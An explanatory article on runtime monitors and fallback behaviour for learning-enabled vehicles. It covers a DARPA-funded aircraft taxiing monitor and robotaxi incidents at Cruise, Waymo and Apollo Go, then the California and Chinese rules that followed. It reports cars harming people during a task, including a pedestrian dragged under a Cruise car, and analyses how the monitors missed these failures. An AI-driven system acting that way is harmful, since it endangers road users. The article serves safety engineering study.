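Collins Aerospace built a monitor that slows a taxiing aircraft before stopping it. The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and addressed a challenge problem from Boeing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centre line from camera images, and the aircraft steers by this estimate. According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the two aims were to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway.

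The design has four monitors:

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity to estimate the distance from the centre line | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line with conventional image processing | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects GPS drift |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |
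| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow a return to normal after slowing or stopping |

The first three are state monitors that use information from sources other than the network. A selector picks the one with the highest confidence, and a separate component orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. This component can slow or halt the aircraft based on the aircraft's current position or on a prediction that it will be too far from the centre line by the time it could stop.

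Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A brief delay can then replace an unnecessary stop. Uber's car, by contrast, maintained its speed while the software kept reclassifying the woman.

Only the fourth monitor tests whether an observation is unfamiliar, and the design uses it to help end an intervention. An unusual image therefore doesn't stop an aircraft that is safely on the centre line, which avoids the problem of the glossy warehouse floor. However, a familiar-looking image could support a return to normal operation while the network is still wrong, so the position monitors have to remain active.

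These monitors can also fail. If the computer vision monitor uses the same camera as the network, a covered lens disables both. The inertial monitor works only briefly, because its errors accumulate. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 2 m after 20 seconds and 18 m after a minute. Without GPS or a usable image, the aircraft would soon have to stop.

Cofer's team tested the design with networks deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi it at noon. In both cases the monitors slowed or halted the aircraft to keep it safe. The chosen times of day suggest that these runs took place in a simulator, and Cofer does not mention a physical aircraft. The team also formally proved that the selector and the component that issues the commands met their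 specifications. Cofer does not report how often the monitors stopped the aircraft needlessly or failed to catch it leaving the runway, so these demonstrations are evidence that the design can work, but not of how often it would fail in service.

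## Robotaxis that stopped wrongly or failed to stop

Uber's test car had an operator at the wheel who could have braked, but a driverless taxi has to carry out its fallback alone or with remote staff who watch through its cameras. Four sets of events between 2023 and 2026 tested such fallbacks in traffic. The public evidence is uneven. An engineering firm has analysed one event almost second by second, while the robotaxi operator in another had still not disclosed the cause five months later.

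### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used it to reconstruct the sequence:

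| Seconds from impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian cross, but the software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, and afterwards recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
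| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car could have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane. It took another half a second to send the brake command, and in that time it covered about 14 of the 21.5 feet.

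After the impact, the car detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, when the pedestrian was under the front wheel. She was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, and the software relied on tracking data from just before the impact. Pulling over would have cleared the lane after a side impact, but with a person under the car, the safe fallback was to stay where it was.

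Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, although an error in the car's map contributed to its decision to move. A monitor that looks for broken sensors or crashed programs would probably not have raised an alarm. One camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

A much cruder check limited the harm by detecting that the wheel's spin didn't match the car's actual motion, which put the car into the degraded mode that stopped it. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Like a residual, the check didn't require knowing what was under the car. But five seconds passed between the wheel spin and the final stop.

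The remote staff connected quickly, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a robotaxi should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. Blocking a lane for half a minute does far less harm than dragging someone. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman infers that this pressure may have encouraged a design that moved off by itself.

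Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis, and the published version is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that it shows the company in the best possible light. The failings it describes are therefore fairly well established, but it may omit others.

Cruise also handled the aftermath of the crash badly. Its remote contractors had seen and heard the collision, but the company first classed it as minor, and its crisis team did not confirm the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. In those briefings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing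 it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### Waymo: a queue for human confirmation

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage.

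Sometimes, however, a car asked remote staff to confirm that its plan was safe. The cars had recognised the dark signals correctly, and asking for help was a sensible fallback for any one of them, but the outage produced more requests at once than the staff could handle. A backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and an employee takes 30 seconds to answer each request. On average, about four cars need an answer at any moment. If the requests are independent, more than ten cars need an answer at once less than 1% of the time, so ten employees seem to be enough.

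Now suppose a blackout makes every car send a request once every ten minutes of driving. The cars send 100 requests a minute at first, but ten employees can answer only 20, so about 500 cars are standing still after ten minutes. The queue eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. Each answer lets a car drive for ten minutes, so at 20 answers a minute, only 200 cars are moving at any time. The other 800 each wait 40 minutes for an answer.

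| Response to the blackout | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten employees | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Twenty employees | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Ten employees, half as many requests per moving car | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Ten employees, a tenth as many requests per moving car | Almost none | Almost none |

Keeping up with the original rate of requests would take at least 50 employees, most of whom would be idle on a normal day. The example also leaves out the effect of stationary cars on the traffic around them, which they slow, possibly creating more situations that need help.

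Waymo mainly chose to reduce the need for confirmation. It said it had introduced confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and was giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark signals "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. During the outage, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

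Fewer requests shorten queues but also reduce human checking in unusual conditions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often staff had rejected a car's plan. Waymo's account is the company's own version of events, and it doesn't include that figure, how many cars got stuck, or how long they were stuck.

Another remedy is to give each request a time limit and a second fallback. A car that gets no answer within 30 seconds could pull over, if the way to the kerb is clear, and keep waiting there. It would still be delayed but would not block an intersection.

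### Apollo Go: stopped cars across Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan, some on elevated highways. At least 100 vehicles were reportedly affected, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100.

The cause is still uncertain. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) collects several of the early explanations, and they differ in how much weight they can bear:

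| Explanation | Who gave it |
| --- | --- |
| A system failure | Wuhan's traffic police, as a preliminary finding |
| A network fault | Customer service, to a stranded passenger |
| A safety self-check that stopped the cars on purpose | An unnamed industry insider, who called it likely |
| A lost link to the cloud, which triggered a stop in place | 凤凰网科技, without naming a source |

The police finding is the only official one, and it is too general to identify what failed. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that an investigation had begun and that it would publish the results. FintecDaily reported that by 5 September Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

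So many cars were stuck at once that the stoppages almost certainly had a common cause. Suppose each car in a fleet of 500 breaks down independently once every 1,000 hours and blocks the road for ten minutes. On average, 0.08 cars would be stuck at any moment, and a hundred at once would practically never happen. A cloud outage, a faulty software update or a badly designed self-check could each stop many cars together, and the number of cars is not enough to tell which of these occurred. Nothing in the police finding suggests that an anomaly detector reacted to unusual sensor readings.

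If the cloud explanation is correct, stopping in the lane was a poor fallback for the fault. A car that loses its connection can no longer get remote help, but its cameras and lidar still work, so it could usually drive to the kerb. Stopping in the lane makes sense when those sensors fail.

The stops created new hazards. 凤凰网科技 reports that several drivers could not avoid the stationary cars and rear-ended them. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, a Korean newspaper article, also mentions collisions and adds that emergency calls did not work properly in some cars. Police said nobody was injured, which is compatible with minor collisions, but the reports don't establish how many collisions there were.

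The operator also struggled to help stranded passengers. One passenger saw a message promising staff within five minutes, waited ten, then reached customer service through the SOS button and was able to get out. Another reportedly spent almost two hours on an elevated road. Long waits are likely when many cars stop at once. If ten recovery crews each need ten minutes per car, clearing 100 cars takes 100 minutes, so the crews couldn't reach every car within five minutes, even if that promise may be realistic for a single breakdown.

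Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had restored them by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In August, Wuhan residents could again call Apollo Go cars in some outer districts, but users in one district reported long waits with no car available.

### Waymo: driving into closed roads

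In 2026, Waymo's cars also kept driving where they should have stopped or turned away. On 18 May, cars entered active construction zones on freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway rides that month. In June it recalled 3,871 robotaxis, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents before the recall. Some cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

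Waymo later resumed freeway service, but the problem returned. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

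The cars did not switch to a suitable fallback. The news reports don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the signs, cones and police vehicles or detected but misinterpreted them, so it is too early to attribute the failures to a detector.

These situations are also difficult for the kinds of monitor described so far. A closed freeway may be emptier than an open one, so a state monitor for imminent collisions has little to detect until the car reaches the workers. Cones and police cars are familiar objects, so a novelty detector may give them a low score. The danger comes from their combined meaning, which is that the car is not allowed to continue. A monitor would need to check whether the road is open, for instance by comparing the scene with closure notices and treating a row of cones across a lane as a boundary.

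California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in the other areas that offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

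On 20 November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis again. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two separate recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control. The second covers intersections where police or city workers direct traffic by hand, and the remedy is a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Police also had to direct traffic at some intersections during the San Francisco blackout, so a car that crosses dark signals more decisively must also recognise an officer telling it to wait.

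As of 21 November, the cars were still off the freeways. The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the agency has not set a date.

Waymo would have to drive a lot to show that an update had made these incidents rarer. Suppose the 13 incidents in the June recall occurred over M miles on freeways. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, Waymo would need about 2.3 × M miles without another incident to show with 95% confidence that the update had cut the rate tenfold. Staged closures on a test track can provide evidence sooner, but only about the layouts testers think of.

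The three cars on Route 101 are another case of vehicles failing together. They run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. A fleet operator could treat the first car's mistake as a warning and route the others away from the closure.

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but Potter notes that this record did not prevent the restriction. Good results over millions of ordinary miles can hide poor behaviour in a rare situation, as they can for an agent that meets an average cost limit.

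### What the rules require when a robotaxi stops

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that applies for a permit to explain, among other things:

- how the car comes to a complete, controlled stop after a dangerous failure of its driving system, moving a safe distance from active traffic lanes "to the extent practicable";
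- what backup systems and abilities the car has if its communication link fails or degrades;
- how the company will deal with a car that has reached a minimal risk condition, including who is responsible for what;
- how the car responds to restricted conditions that the company has identified, such as fog or construction zones.

These rules let the company design the stop. They would allow a vehicle to stop in its lane or pull over, and they don't set the kind of general waiting period after a collision that Koopman recommends. The UN regulation adopted in June also leaves the end state open. The term "minimal risk condition" can mislead, because it doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. Koopman points out that the engineering standard behind the term defines it only as a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash.

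Since July, California has also required remote staff to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds and to be able to immobilise the car, have it move as directed or let a responder move it. When officials declare an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can impose immediate restrictions if it finds an "imminent hazard", the phrase it used about Waymo in November.

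None of these provisions limits how many cars may stop at once or requires a company to show that it could handle a hundred simultaneous stops. The order to leave an emergency zone applies to a whole fleet, but cars without a connection, or stuck in a queue for human confirmation, might not be able to comply. A mass stop would also make the 30-second limit much harder to meet, because many responders could call at once.

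China's proposed rule deals more directly with one possible common cause, the loss of remote support. The draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires the driving system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技. A fleet that meets this requirement should be less likely to stop all at once because of a cloud outage. A faulty software update could still stop the whole fleet, since every car would have the same fault. Operators can reduce that risk by updating a few cars first. They can also rehearse a mass stop in simulation by cutting the remote link to many cars at once and measuring how many block a lane and how long the last one waits for help.
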